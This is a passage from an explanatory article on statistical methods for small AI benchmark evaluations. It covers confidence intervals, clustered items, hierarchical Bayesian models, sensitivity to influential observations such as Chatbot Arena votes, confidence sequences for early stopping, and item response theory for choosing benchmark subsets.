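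HumanEval has 164 problems, which puts it in the disputed range. If a model solves 137 of them, the usual interval is 77.9% to 89.2% and the Wilson interval is 77.1% to 88.4%, a difference that would affect hardly any decisions. If a model solves 160, the usual interval is 95.2% to 99.9% and the Wilson interval is 93.9% to 99.0%. The lower ends differ by only 1.3 points, but the difference matters more when the concern is failures, because the highest failure rate in the interval is 4.8% with the usual method and 6.1% with Wilson's.

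Bowyer and colleagues mainly argue that evaluators lose nothing by switching to the alternatives, which are as easy to use and perform no worse in large samples. This is convincing for a single pass/fail score on independent items. But Miller's formula also works for partial credit and for averages over several runs of each item, whereas the Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and simple Beta intervals require a count of passes and failures.

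Other Bayesian methods can handle some of these cases. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) uses the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two grades, and combines repeated runs of each item. Since it models each item's outcomes separately, its interval describes accuracy on those items, not on new ones. The paper also proposes declaring a difference between two models only when their intervals do not overlap, which is stricter than an ordinary significance test. If two independent scores have equal standard errors, they must differ by 3.9 of those standard errors rather than 2.8.

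A more direct comparison uses the posteriors. Suppose model A passes 24 of 30 items and model B passes 27 of another 30. Bowyer and colleagues' procedure draws a few thousand accuracies from each model's Beta posterior and counts how often B's is higher. In this example, B's is higher in about 85% of the draws, so under uniform priors there is about an 85% chance that B is the better model.

Evaluators can choose an interval without settling the general dispute between Bayesian and other statistics. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a software package for small evaluations, takes a non-Bayesian approach overall but acknowledges that one of the intervals it recommends is evidence in favour of Bayesian methods. It considers reporting no uncertainty far riskier than choosing an imperfect method.

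### Related items

A reading test may have ten questions about the same passage, and a safety test may have ten versions of the same harmful request. If a model misunderstands the passage, it will probably get several of the questions wrong. The evaluator learns less from ten such items than from ten unrelated ones, so a confidence interval calculated as if they were independent is too narrow.

The size of the effect depends on the number of items in each group, m, and on the correlation ρ (rho) between the results of two items from the same group. Each of the n items contributes a variance of p(1 − p) to the total number of passes. It also has m − 1 partners in its group, and contributes a covariance of ρp(1 − p) with each. Adding these up and dividing by n² gives the variance of the score:

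p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*. The number of items divided by the design effect is the *effective sample size*, the number of independent items that would provide as much information.

Suppose an evaluation has 100 items in ten groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between items in the same group. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the 100 items are equivalent to about 53 independent ones. At a score of 80%, the standard error rises from 4.0 points to 5.5. With 50 items in each group, the 500 items are equivalent to about 85 independent ones. Adding more items to the same ten groups cannot raise the effective sample size above 10/0.1 = 100, but adding new groups can.

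Repeated runs of one item also form a group. The correlation between runs is the share of the variance that lies between items, and the design effect gives the same formula as before for combining items and runs.

Miller measured the size of this effect by comparing the ordinary standard error with one that accounts for groups of related questions, using results of Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each text, and MGSM has the same mathematics questions in ten languages. For each benchmark, squaring the ratio of the grouped standard error to the ordinary one gives the design effect, and dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

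| Benchmark | Items | Groups | Ratio of standard errors | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but carries much less information about how well a model would do on new texts. For MGSM, the ratio corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between translations of the same question.

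An evaluator does not need to know ρ in advance. Miller recommends the *clustered standard error*, which estimates the effect from the results. For each group, the evaluator adds up the differences between the item scores and the overall average. Then

clustered standard error = (1/n) × sqrt(sum over groups of (group total)²).

If the items in a group tend to succeed and fail together, their differences add up to a large total, but the differences mostly cancel if the items are unrelated.

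This formula works well with hundreds of groups but poorly with a handful. With a single group, the differences from the average always add up to zero, so the formula gives a standard error of zero. With two equal groups that score 90% and 70%, it gives 7.1 points, whereas treating the two group averages as a sample of two gives 10. With J groups of equal size, the estimated variance is on average (J − 1)/J of its true value. Multiplying by J/(J − 1) corrects this bias, but the estimate is still very noisy when there are few groups. With five groups whose averages follow a normal distribution, the estimated variance would typically be off by about 70%.

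Bowyer and colleagues' simulations confirm that clustered standard errors can fail in small data sets. They generated items in groups of varying difficulty, and both the ordinary and the clustered intervals fell short of their intended coverage when data were scarce. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of having few groups from that of having few items. Items within a group were also unusually similar. Given how the simulation sets difficulty, the correlation within a group was above 0.59 in half the data sets, about twice the figure for MGSM. The shortfall in coverage may be smaller in evaluations with weaker correlations.

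### Borrowing information across tasks

In that simulation, only a Bayesian model of the groups reached the intended coverage. The model assumes that each group has its own accuracy, which varies around an overall accuracy θ. Group accuracies follow the distribution Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)), where d is a second unknown that is larger when the accuracies are closer together. The correlation within a group is then 1/(d + 1). To fit the model, Bowyer and colleagues drew 10,000 pairs of θ and d from the prior, weighted each pair by the probability of the observed results given that pair, and took the interval for θ from the weighted draws. Unlike the clustered standard error, this interval accounts for uncertainty about how much accuracy varies between groups.

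A model of this kind is called *hierarchical* because it has one level for items, another for groups and perhaps more above them. It can also improve the estimates for the groups themselves. Suppose the overall accuracy is 70% and d is 9, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.1. The best estimate for a group with k passes in m items is then

(9 × 0.7 + k) / (9 + m).

If a model passes two out of five items in one category, its raw score there is 40%, but the estimate is 59%. If it passes 40 out of 100, the estimate is 42%. The fewer items a category has, the more its estimate depends on the other categories. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*. It is useful for benchmarks such as FrontierMath, where some subject categories had fewer than three problems, according to Bowyer and colleagues. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli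 and colleagues, 2016) reported that analysing results from many data sets together reduced the estimation error compared with averaging each one separately.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, brought the approach to AI evaluations in *HiBayES* (2025). They designed their software partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 results each. Their models work with the log-odds of the success rate p, ln(p/(1 − p)). Log-odds can take any value, and converting them back always gives a rate between 0% and 100%. In one example, they estimated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at 47% on 1,257 coding questions (interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions (interval 83% to 85%).

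Averaging over all the questions would give about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two domains. Luettgau and colleagues describe the 78% as an overestimate, but it measures something different from the model's estimate, because it weights questions equally rather than domains. An evaluator who wants to weight domains equally can do so without the model by averaging the two domain scores. The model adds an interval for overall performance that is wide enough to span both domains. That width is appropriate if coding and reasoning are a sample from many possible domains, since results from two domains are little evidence about the rest.

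Keller and colleagues use a related method, the *generalized linear mixed model*, to estimate accuracy on new items. The model relates the log-odds of a correct answer to the AI model's ability and the item's difficulty, and treats the difficulties as random draws from a distribution. They tested it on simulated data and on the results of 22 AI models on three benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. NIST reports that on GPQA-Diamond the estimates were similar to simple averages. The intervals were widest for the simple average of a single set of results, narrower for the average of several runs per item, and narrowest for the mixed model.

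The mixed model also shows where the variation comes from. The tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one that asks whether an argument is valid. Compared with the argument task, the models answered the same table question more consistently across runs, but their performance varied more from question to question. More runs would therefore reduce the margin of error more on the argument task, while more questions would reduce it more on the table task. Evaluators can also use the mixed model's estimates of question difficulty to find faulty questions. On GPQA-Diamond, these estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned.

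Still, fitting a mixed model cannot show whether the whole set of items happens to be easier than the population of items. If all 22 AI models score well, the reason may be easy items or good models. Narrower intervals come from extra assumptions about how abilities and difficulties combine, so they are an improvement only if those assumptions are roughly right.

Results from models tested earlier can also add information. Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, ran six OpenAI models ten times on each of 50 questions. The six models divide the scale of ability into seven intervals, and the method calculates the probability that a new model belongs in each. A correct answer counts for more when only the stronger reference models tend to get that question right. With 20 questions, the method still assigned at least 65% probability to one interval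 for each of five new models, but with ten or fewer, the highest probability fell below 50%.

This extra precision depends on the same questions being hard for the new model as for the reference models. The method treats a model's answers as independent once its ability is known, so a model that is strong in mathematics and weak in general knowledge would not fit. Xiao and colleagues found that knowledge-heavy questions separated OpenAI's o1 from DeepSeek-R1, which suggests that a single scale of ability does not capture every relevant difference between models. Their experiment shows that the method gives confident results with 20 questions, but not how often those results are right, because nobody knows the true ranking.

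### When the model or the prior is wrong

A poor prior does little harm when there is plenty of data, but it can determine the result when there are only ten items. Suppose earlier models passed about 80% of similar items, and an evaluator expresses this as a prior worth 20 items, Beta(16, 4). If a new model then passes three out of ten, the posterior is Beta(19, 11), with a mean of 63% and an interval of about 46% to 79%. A uniform prior would give a wider interval, 11% to 61%. If the new model really is much worse than its predecessors, a change evaluators partly aim to detect, the narrower interval is probably wrong.

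Researchers disagree about how much prior knowledge to include. Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors so that the error bars depend only on the benchmark results. They accept that an informative prior can narrow the interval, but think the knowledge it requires is usually unavailable or unreliable. Luettgau and colleagues answer the general complaint that priors are subjective by noting that analysts have to state them openly, so others can criticise them. They think a uniform prior is often unreasonable because evaluators usually have some idea of how hard a test is. They prefer mildly informative priors and recommend generating results from the prior alone to check that they look sensible.

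Even a prior that looks mild can be strong in a hierarchical model. In Luettgau and colleagues' coding and reasoning example, the prior for the spread between domains has a typical size of 0.1 on the log-odds scale, or about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. The two domains differed by about 1.8 on that scale, but there were thousands of answers, so the data easily outweighed the prior. Suppose instead that each domain had ten items, and the model passed five in one and eight in the other. With the same prior, both estimates would be a little above 60% and less than a percentage point apart, even though the raw scores were 50% and 80%.

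Stable results are weak evidence that a hierarchical model is accurate. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with the *cluster bootstrap*, which resamples whole groups of items. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap estimates. Partial pooling is meant to have this effect, which can make small samples much more useful. But a strong prior can also keep estimates stable by holding them near the wrong value. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the estimates with a known true value, as in a simulation, or with a much larger set of results.

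The usual software diagnostics do not settle this either. HiBayES estimates the posterior by running several random searches, called chains, and checking that they agree. Agreement means that the software has computed the posterior correctly for the chosen model, but the model itself may be wrong. A mixed model could be wrong if, for example, a benchmark contained broken items that no system can pass, because the item difficulties would then not follow the single bell curve that such models commonly assume. NIST notes that mixed models offer some ways to check their assumptions, and HiBayES is intended for people who have already explored their data and understand the candidate models.

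Luettgau and colleagues' rule for comparing two AI models needs care when samples are small. They conclude that the models perform equally well if the narrower of the two credible intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. Suppose model A passes 240 of 300 items, which gives an interval of about 75% to 84%, and model B passes seven of ten, which gives an interval of about 40% to 90%. Under the rule, they count as equal, although B could be 30 points worse. B's interval contains A's only because B was tested on so few items. To show that two models are equally good, an evaluator can instead choose the largest difference that would not matter, say five points, and calculate the posterior probability that the true difference is smaller. That probability will be low if one of the models was tested on only ten items.

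## How strongly does an early estimate depend on the first few examples?

A model that passes its first three items scores 100%, and failing the fourth lowers its score to 75%. Evaluators often see such early scores because results arrive one at a time and small evaluations end after only a few. *Early-sample sensitivity* is how much an estimate based on few observations changes when someone alters, removes or redraws some of them. The phrase is not an established technical term. Evaluators can measure this sensitivity by calculating how the estimate changes when they alter a single result, add imaginary earlier results, remove the most influential observations, or stop as soon as the outcome looks clear.

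### Changing one result

After n pass/fail items, changing one result moves the average by 1/n. That is 33 percentage points after three items, 10 after ten, 3.3 after 30 and 1 after 100. Every item has equal weight in the final average, and the first only seems more important because the evaluator sees it when there are few other results. Changing the first three results can move the average by up to 30 points after ten items and up to 3 points after 100.

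Because each item can do so little, the average as a whole is unlikely to be far wrong. The statistician Wassily Hoeffding turned this into an exact guarantee in 1963. Suppose the evaluator uncovers the n results one by one and recalculates the expected final score each time. The expectation starts at the true accuracy p and ends at the observed score. Each result moves it by (1 − p)/n for a pass or by −p/n for a failure. These steps average zero, and their two possible values are exactly 1/n apart. Hoeffding showed that any random step X that averages zero and has a range of c satisfies

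E[exp(λX)] ≤ exp(λ²c²/8)

for every number λ, where E stands for the average. The error in the score is the sum of n independent steps with c = 1/n, so the n bounds multiply:

E[exp(λ × error)] ≤ exp(λ²/(8n)).

A quantity that is never negative reaches k times its average with probability at most 1/k. The probability that the error is t or more is therefore at most exp(λ²/(8n) − λt). This is smallest at λ = 4nt, where it equals exp(−2nt²). The same argument covers errors in the other direction, which doubles the bound:

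P(|error| ≥ t) ≤ 2exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives a margin of t = sqrt(ln 40/(2n)), which is 24.8 percentage points for 30 items and 7.8 for 300.

These margins are wide. For 30 items, the usual formula gives 14.3 points at a score of 80% and 17.9 at 50%, where results vary most. The wider margins come with a guarantee that holds for every true accuracy and every number of items, as long as the items are independent and the evaluator fixed their number in advance. Hoeffding's bound also works for partial credit between 0 and 1.

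The argument also applies to scores in which some items count more than others. If changing item i can move the score by at most c_i, the bound becomes 2exp(−2t²/Σc_i²), which is known as the *bounded-differences inequality*. Suppose five of 30 tasks carry half the marks and the other 25 share the rest equally. Each of the five can then move the score by 10 points and each of the others by 2, so Σc_i² is 0.06 instead of 0.033. The margin grows from 25 points to 33, about the same as for 17 equally weighted tasks. The bound helps little when a single observation can move the estimate a long way, as in forecasts of rare behaviour from the ten most extreme prompts.

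### Adding prior counts

An evaluator can steady an early estimate by starting with imaginary results. With s passes in n items, the estimate is

(s + a)/(n + a + b),

as if the model had already passed a items and failed b. (This is also the mean of the Beta posterior behind the Bayesian intervals.) Changing one real result now moves the estimate by 1/(n + a + b) instead of 1/n. Laplace's *rule of succession* uses one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure. After three passes in three trials it gives (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%, as the probability that the model passes the next item.

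| Prior counts | 3 of 3 passed | 2 of 3 passed | Effect of one result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 66.7% | 33.3 points |
| ½ and ½ | 87.5% | 62.5% | 25.0 points |
| 1 and 1 (Laplace) | 80.0% | 60.0% | 20.0 points |
| 5 and 5 | 61.5% | 53.8% | 7.7 points |

The drawback of Laplace's rule is that it biases early estimates towards a prior estimate of 50%. With three items, the data get 60% of the weight and the prior gets 40%. If a model's true accuracy is 95%, the estimate averages only 77% after three items, 92% after 30 and 94% after 100.

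Whether Laplace's rule improves on the raw score depends on the model's true accuracy. For a model at 80%, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) after three items is 23 points for the raw score and 18 for Laplace's rule. For a model at 95%, it is 13 points for the raw score and 20 for Laplace's rule. With three items, Laplace's rule does better for any true accuracy between about 12% and 88%. Safety evaluations often measure rates outside that range, where the rule's prior, centred on 50%, makes early estimates more stable but less accurate.

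*Exemplars in Disguise* (Houghton and Kapatsinski, 2026) used simulated language learners to show that prior counts can also change which pattern seems to emerge first in a stream of data. Jian and Manning had earlier followed GPT-2, an early language model, through its training and found that its predictions distinguished two classes of verbs about 50 training steps before they distinguished verbs within a class. A simple learner that only counted words showed the opposite order, and Jian and Manning concluded that GPT-2 had a bias towards learning abstract categories first.

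Houghton and Kapatsinski simulated learners that could not form categories. For every verb, each learner kept a separate tally of which of 1,000 words came next, starting with k imaginary sightings of each word. Differences between individual verbs appeared first when k was small, and differences between verb classes appeared first when k was large. If k is 0.01, the imaginary sightings total ten, and a single real sighting raises a word's estimated probability from 0.1% to 9.2%. If k is 1, they total 1,000, and the same real sighting raises it only to 0.2%. The order of learning is therefore poor evidence of a bias towards abstraction, since a change in sensitivity to single observations can reverse that order.

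Another way to judge an early estimate is by how well it predicts the next result. Under *logarithmic loss*, a predictor that gave probability q to the actual result loses −log₂ q bits. The loss is zero if q was 1, one bit if q was 0.5, and infinite if q was 0. If a model has passed every example so far, the raw average predicts with certainty that it will pass the next one, so the loss is infinite if the model fails.

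Krichevsky and Trofimov studied the predictor with half an imaginary pass and half an imaginary failure. They compared it with the best constant prediction, which someone could choose only after seeing all the results. For any sequence of n results, in any order, the Krichevsky-Trofimov predictor loses at most

½ log₂ n + 1

bits more in total. The limit is 2.7 bits for ten results and 6.0 bits for 1,000, so a hundred times as many results add only 3.3 bits.

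Much of the loss can come from the first few items, though a limit on the total does not prove that it does. When a model passes every item, the predictor loses 1 bit on the first item, 2.5 bits over the first ten and 5.8 bits over all 1,000. The first 1% of the items therefore accounts for about 43% of the total loss, and the thousandth prediction adds less than a thousandth of a bit. Laplace's rule, whose prior has twice the weight, loses 3.5 bits over the first ten items and 10.0 over 1,000.

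### How few observations could reverse the conclusion?

A small shift in a score may not matter unless it changes the conclusion. Medical researchers use the *fragility index* to measure how easily a conclusion could change. *Fragility Index for Time-to-Event Endpoints in Single-Arm Clinical Trials* (2024) defines the index as the smallest number of patients whose outcomes would have to change for a result to stop being statistically significant. Many trials that reported effects on mortality had a low fragility index.

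The same count works for a comparison of two models. On a 30-item test, six disagreements that all favour model B are just enough for significance, with a p-value of 0.031. If B had failed one of those six items, the p-value would be 0.063, so the fragility index is 1. At the rate of disagreement between the supposedly identical runs in *WatchPoint*, the results on three or four of the 30 items would change, so a rerun might not give a significant difference.

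Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, ask how far an estimate could move if someone dropped a small share of the data, say 1%, chosen to change the estimate the most. Trying every possible choice is impractical even for modest data sets. There are more than a billion ways to drop four observations out of 400, and at one second per analysis, trying them all would take over 33 years.

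The shortcut gives every observation a weight of 1 and treats removal as lowering that weight to 0. An observation's *influence score* is the rate at which the estimate changes as that observation's weight changes, calculated as a derivative. The analyst adds up the most damaging 1% of scores to predict the effect of dropping those observations, then drops them and repeats the analysis. If the conclusion changes, this proves that it depends on them.

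For a plain average, the influence score of an item is its distance from the average, divided by n. A model that passes 24 of 30 items scores 80%, so a passed item has an influence of 0.2/30 and a failed one −0.8/30. The method predicts that removing a pass lowers the score by 0.67 percentage points and removing a failure raises it by 2.67, close to the exact changes of 0.69 and 2.76. When a score is high, each failure therefore has far more influence than each pass.

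Broderick and colleagues examined a trial of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The loans appeared to reduce business profits by $4.55 per fortnight, with a standard error of $5.88. Removing one particular household changed the estimate to a gain of $0.40, and removing 15 households changed it to a statistically significant gain of $7.03. The original estimate was less than one standard error from zero, so its sign was never well established. But in other studies, Broderick and colleagues also found statistically significant results that could be overturned by removing less than 1% of the data, while some results withstood the removal of 5% or even 10%.

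This kind of sensitivity differs from sampling error most obviously in that more data doesn't necessarily reduce it. Suppose model B beats model A by one percentage point on 100,000 shared items, and their results differ on 15% of them. The lead is about eight standard errors, too large to plausibly be due to luck in the draw of items. But it is a lead of only 1,000 items, so removing 1,001 of the items that only B passed would put A ahead. With ten million items and the same percentages, the lead would be about 80 standard errors, and removing just over 1% of the items, again from those only B passed, would still reverse it.

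The standard error is generally σ/sqrt(n), where σ measures how noisy the estimate is per observation, so it shrinks as data accumulate. The effect of removing the worst 1% of observations stays roughly constant, at about 0.027σ according to Broderick and colleagues when the influence scores follow a normal distribution. The usual 95% margin, 1.96σ/sqrt(n), is larger than that until there are about 5,400 observations. With tens or hundreds of items, ordinary sampling error is therefore the bigger threat, and worst-case removal is mostly informative for large data sets.

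### Two votes out of 57,477

Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one, has such a large data set. It ranks models with the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each model i a score θ_i and sets the probability that model i beats model j at 1/(1 + exp(θ_j − θ_i)). A vote has more influence when the scores made that outcome less likely.

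Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied Broderick and colleagues' method to old votes from this and similar sites in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*. The votes were cast when two versions of GPT-4 led the rankings. Removing two of 57,477 votes, or 0.003%, swapped first and second place. In both removed votes, the runner-up had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Huang and colleagues also removed 1% of the votes at random, 100 times for each site.

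| Votes | Total | Removals that change the leader | Same leader after random 1% removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (human votes) | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 77% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 100% |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) | 100% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) | 100% |
| MT-bench (human votes) | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) | 100% |

The random removals show that the two GPT-4 versions were effectively tied. Dropping a random 1% of the data moves an estimate by about a tenth of its standard error, so if that changed the leader 23% of the time, the gap between the two must have been less than a tenth of a standard error. An ordinary confidence interval for the difference would have shown the tie without any search for influential votes. On the other sites, the leader survived every random removal but not the removal of a few dozen chosen votes, which is better evidence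 that worst-case removal measures something different from random removal.

Huang and colleagues object that accounting for uncertainty does not make the rankings robust. Chatbot Arena also publishes a ranking in which models share a place unless their confidence intervals are clearly separate. Removing 29 votes, or 0.05%, still changed which models shared first place. This is partly because this ranking has a sharp threshold too, so a very small change in the votes can move a model into a tie for first if its interval only just misses the leader's.

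Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because experts did the judging and the questions were carefully designed. But MT-bench also compared only six models, and its top model may have had a larger lead. They found that robustness depends on the gap in scores, so the table alone can't show how much of MT-bench's robustness comes from the quality of the votes and how much from the size of the lead.

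### When is influence excessive?

Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, criticise treating a reversal as a sign of trouble. The most influential set is the most extreme of a vast number of possible sets, so its influence will be large even in ordinary data. They worked out how large that influence should be by chance in linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent with several variables. Their test divides the remaining data into blocks, finds the greatest influence within each, and uses those values to estimate how often chance would produce an influence as great as the one observed.

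In data on 20,800 law students, removing 77 records changed one estimated racial difference from −0.041 to a statistically significant +0.112. By the test, the influence of those records was within normal variation. Removing a different set of 17 records only shrank the estimate to −0.022, but by the same test their influence was excessive (p = 0.019). In a set of 1,295 sparrow measurements, a clear relation between head size and leg length was obscured by a single bird. Konrad and Kuschnig suspect that someone entered two of its measurements in the wrong columns.

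The disagreement with Broderick and colleagues is limited, because they also say that a result can be sensitive when the data contain no errors and the statistical model is correct, and they advise against discarding such results. They use the measure to judge whether a finding would carry over to a slightly different population, which remains an open question even if the influence is normal. Konrad and Kuschnig's test is more useful for deciding whether particular records need inspection. The test applies to linear regression and not to the Bradley-Terry model, so it does not settle the case of the two Chatbot Arena votes.

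A search can miss a set of observations whose removal would substantially change an estimate, so finding no such set is weaker evidence than finding one. Influence scores treat each observation separately, but one outlier can hide the effect of another until both are removed. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) calls this problem masking. Better search methods reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. The method in *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) can handle millions of observations, and the paper recommends auditing data this way to find contaminated or duplicated records as well as unstable estimates.

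### Stopping when the result looks clear

The intervals for small samples in the previous section assume that the evaluator chose the number of items beforehand. In practice it is tempting to watch the results and stop once they look convincing, especially if each item takes hours of expert time. This makes the first few items more important, because their results can affect whether the evaluator runs any more.

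Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70%, and the evaluator plans to run ten items but stops after three if the model passes them all. The model passes all three 34% of the time, and the evaluator then reports a score of 100%. The average reported score across all runs is 77%, seven points too high, even though the evaluator records every result correctly.

Repeated significance tests have a similar problem. The usual false-alarm rate of 5% applies to a single look at the data, and each additional look is another chance for the running result to cross the threshold by luck. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 that, for normally distributed data and equally spaced looks, the false-alarm rate rises to about 8% with two looks, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 25% with twenty, and it approaches 100% as the number of looks keeps growing.

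A higher threshold can correct for repeated looks at the results if the evaluator fixes the number of looks in advance. With five equally spaced looks, requiring a difference of 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96 brings the overall false-alarm rate back to 5%. This correction makes each interval about 23% wider and relies on the normal approximation, which is poor when the first look comes after only a few items.

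A *confidence sequence* lets the evaluator check the results as often as they like. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, built so that there is a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The evaluator can therefore stop for any reason, including that the latest interval looks good, and that interval is still valid.

The simplest way to build one is to divide the 5% error allowance among all possible values of n. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing claims about the internal mechanisms of AI models, gives the nth look a share of 6/(π²n²). These shares add up to exactly 1 over all n. Putting each share into Hoeffding's bound gives a margin of

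sqrt(ln(2π²n²/(6 × 0.05))/(2n)).

Howard and colleagues (2021) and others have developed narrower sequences. One of them, the *normal mixture*, goes back to work by Herbert Robbins around 1970. The evaluator can tune it to be most precise near a chosen number of items. The table compares the margins of error with Hoeffding's margin for a single planned look. The last column shows the normal mixture tuned to 30 items.

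| Items | One planned look | Any number of looks, divided allowance | Any number of looks, normal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.9 points | 66.3 points | 50.0 points |
| 30 | 24.8 points | 42.8 points | 27.7 points |
| 100 | 13.6 points | 25.9 points | 15.6 points |
| 300 | 7.8 points | 16.1 points | 9.4 points |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 9.5 points | 5.4 points |

With the divided allowance, an evaluator who wants to be free to stop at any time needs about 111 items to match the margin that a single planned look gives with 30. With the normal mixture, the margin at 30 items is only three points wider than for a single planned look, but at 28 points it is still too wide for most purposes. A confidence sequence can save items when a model is far better or worse than the level it is being compared with, but an estimate from ten results will still be imprecise.

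### Betting against a candidate accuracy

Hoeffding's bound allows for the largest possible variation, so all the margins in the table are wider than necessary when a model passes or fails nearly everything. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed confidence sequences that adapt to the variation in the data, using an imaginary betting game. For each candidate accuracy m, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on the next result. Each result multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(x − m), where x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and λ is the size of the bet. If m is the true accuracy, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. So the confidence sequence keeps every m for which the gambler has not yet reached 20 units.

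With a candidate accuracy of 50% and a bet of λ = 1, each pass multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 and each failure halves it. The gambler has 17.1 units after seven straight passes and 25.6 after eight, so the evaluator can rule out 50% after the eighth. An evaluator who had planned a single one-sided test could have ruled it out after five straight passes, which a model with 50% accuracy would achieve only 3% of the time. In this example, checking after every item therefore requires three more items.

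In this game, a single early failure delays the evaluator's conclusion by three items. If the model fails the first item and passes all the others, the gambler needs ten passes instead of eight, so the evaluator can rule out 50% only after 11 items. A failure on the fourth item would cause the same delay, because the order of the multiplications doesn't affect the product.

### Confidence sequences in AI evaluation

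Several papers from 2026 use confidence sequences to decide when to stop testing. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, researchers alter parts of a model and check whether a proposed explanation predicts the effect. They can check the results after 100, 500 or 1,000 interventions, and stop once the lower end of the interval exceeds the required level. If that level is 90% and the observed rate stays at 97%, they need nearly 2,000 interventions at 95% confidence under the paper's formula. A single planned look with Hoeffding's bound would need about 380, but they would have to guess that number before seeing any results.

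*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) combines cheap scores for every case with human checks of some. It builds one confidence sequence for the average cheap score and another for the average difference between the human and cheap scores, then adds them. This corrects the bias of the cheap scores and lets the evaluator stop as soon as one option is clearly the best. The correction becomes imprecise if human checks are rare. Under the paper's bound, halving the minimum probability of a human check doubles the range the second sequence must allow for.

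The same approach can measure how often a model breaks a rule when it answers a particular prompt. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) samples answers until the interval for the violation rate lies entirely above or below a limit. But the paper's formula gives an interval slightly too narrow for its claim to hold however many answers are sampled. If the true rate were 50%, the running average would be certain to leave the interval eventually.

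In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) try to narrow the interval sooner by choosing which questions to ask. Their method uses earlier models' results to predict how likely the new model is to answer each question correctly, then favours the questions that should narrow the interval fastest. If the predictions are poor, the interval remains valid but narrows more slowly. Concentrating on a few questions also slows the narrowing, because the bets must then stay small in case a rarely asked question gets a surprising answer.

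In experiments, picking questions uniformly at random sometimes worked better than using more elaborate selection rules. Even when stopping early is statistically valid, the resulting interval applies only to accuracy on that benchmark, because the set of questions is fixed.

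## Can a small chosen set stand in for a large one?

With 30 random items, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Several research groups have tried to get more precise estimates from few items by choosing them carefully. Most of their methods start from records of how earlier models did on every item of a large benchmark. If the models that pass one question nearly always pass another, an evaluator could drop one of the two.

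### Keeping one item from each group

Anchor Points, a method by Vivek and colleagues, groups items that have similar results across earlier models. Each result is either a pass or failure or the model's confidence in the right answer. The evaluator makes as many groups as there are items to run. The new model answers only the most central item in each group, and the evaluator weights each answer by the size of its group.

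Suppose a benchmark is divided into three groups containing 50%, 30% and 20% of its items, and one item is kept from each. If a model passes the items from the first and third groups and fails the one from the second, its estimated score is 70%. If it would fail half of the first group, the estimate is 25 points too high. The method therefore relies on the new model passing or failing the items in a group together, as earlier models did.

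### Item response theory

Item response theory, which researchers developed for tests of people, describes each item by a formula:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability. The item's *difficulty*, b, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. Its *discrimination*, a, determines how steeply that chance rises with ability. A model one unit above an item's difficulty has an 88% chance of passing if a is 2 but only 62% if a is 0.5. For a model one unit below, the chances are 12% and 38%. The item with the higher discrimination therefore separates the two models much better.

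Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, used this theory to shrink popular benchmarks. They estimated the values for each item from earlier models' results, grouped items with similar values, and kept the item nearest the centre of each group. To score a new model, the evaluator finds the θ that makes the model's results on the kept items most probable, then uses it to calculate the model's chance of passing each of the other items. The estimated score is the average of the actual results on the kept items and the calculated chances for the rest, with every item counted equally. A refined version mixes this estimate with a weighted average like the one in Anchor Points. *tinyBenchmarks* reported that 100 chosen items were enough to estimate accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects with 14,000 items.

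The estimate of θ can fail when very few items are kept. If a model passes all of them, a higher θ always fits better, so the formula predicts that the model would pass the entire benchmark.

### Adaptive testing

An *adaptive test* chooses each item according to the answers so far. It usually starts with an item of medium difficulty, estimates θ from the result, runs the item that would tell most about a model of that ability, and repeats. A common measure of how much an item tells is its *Fisher information*:

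information = a² × P(1 − P)

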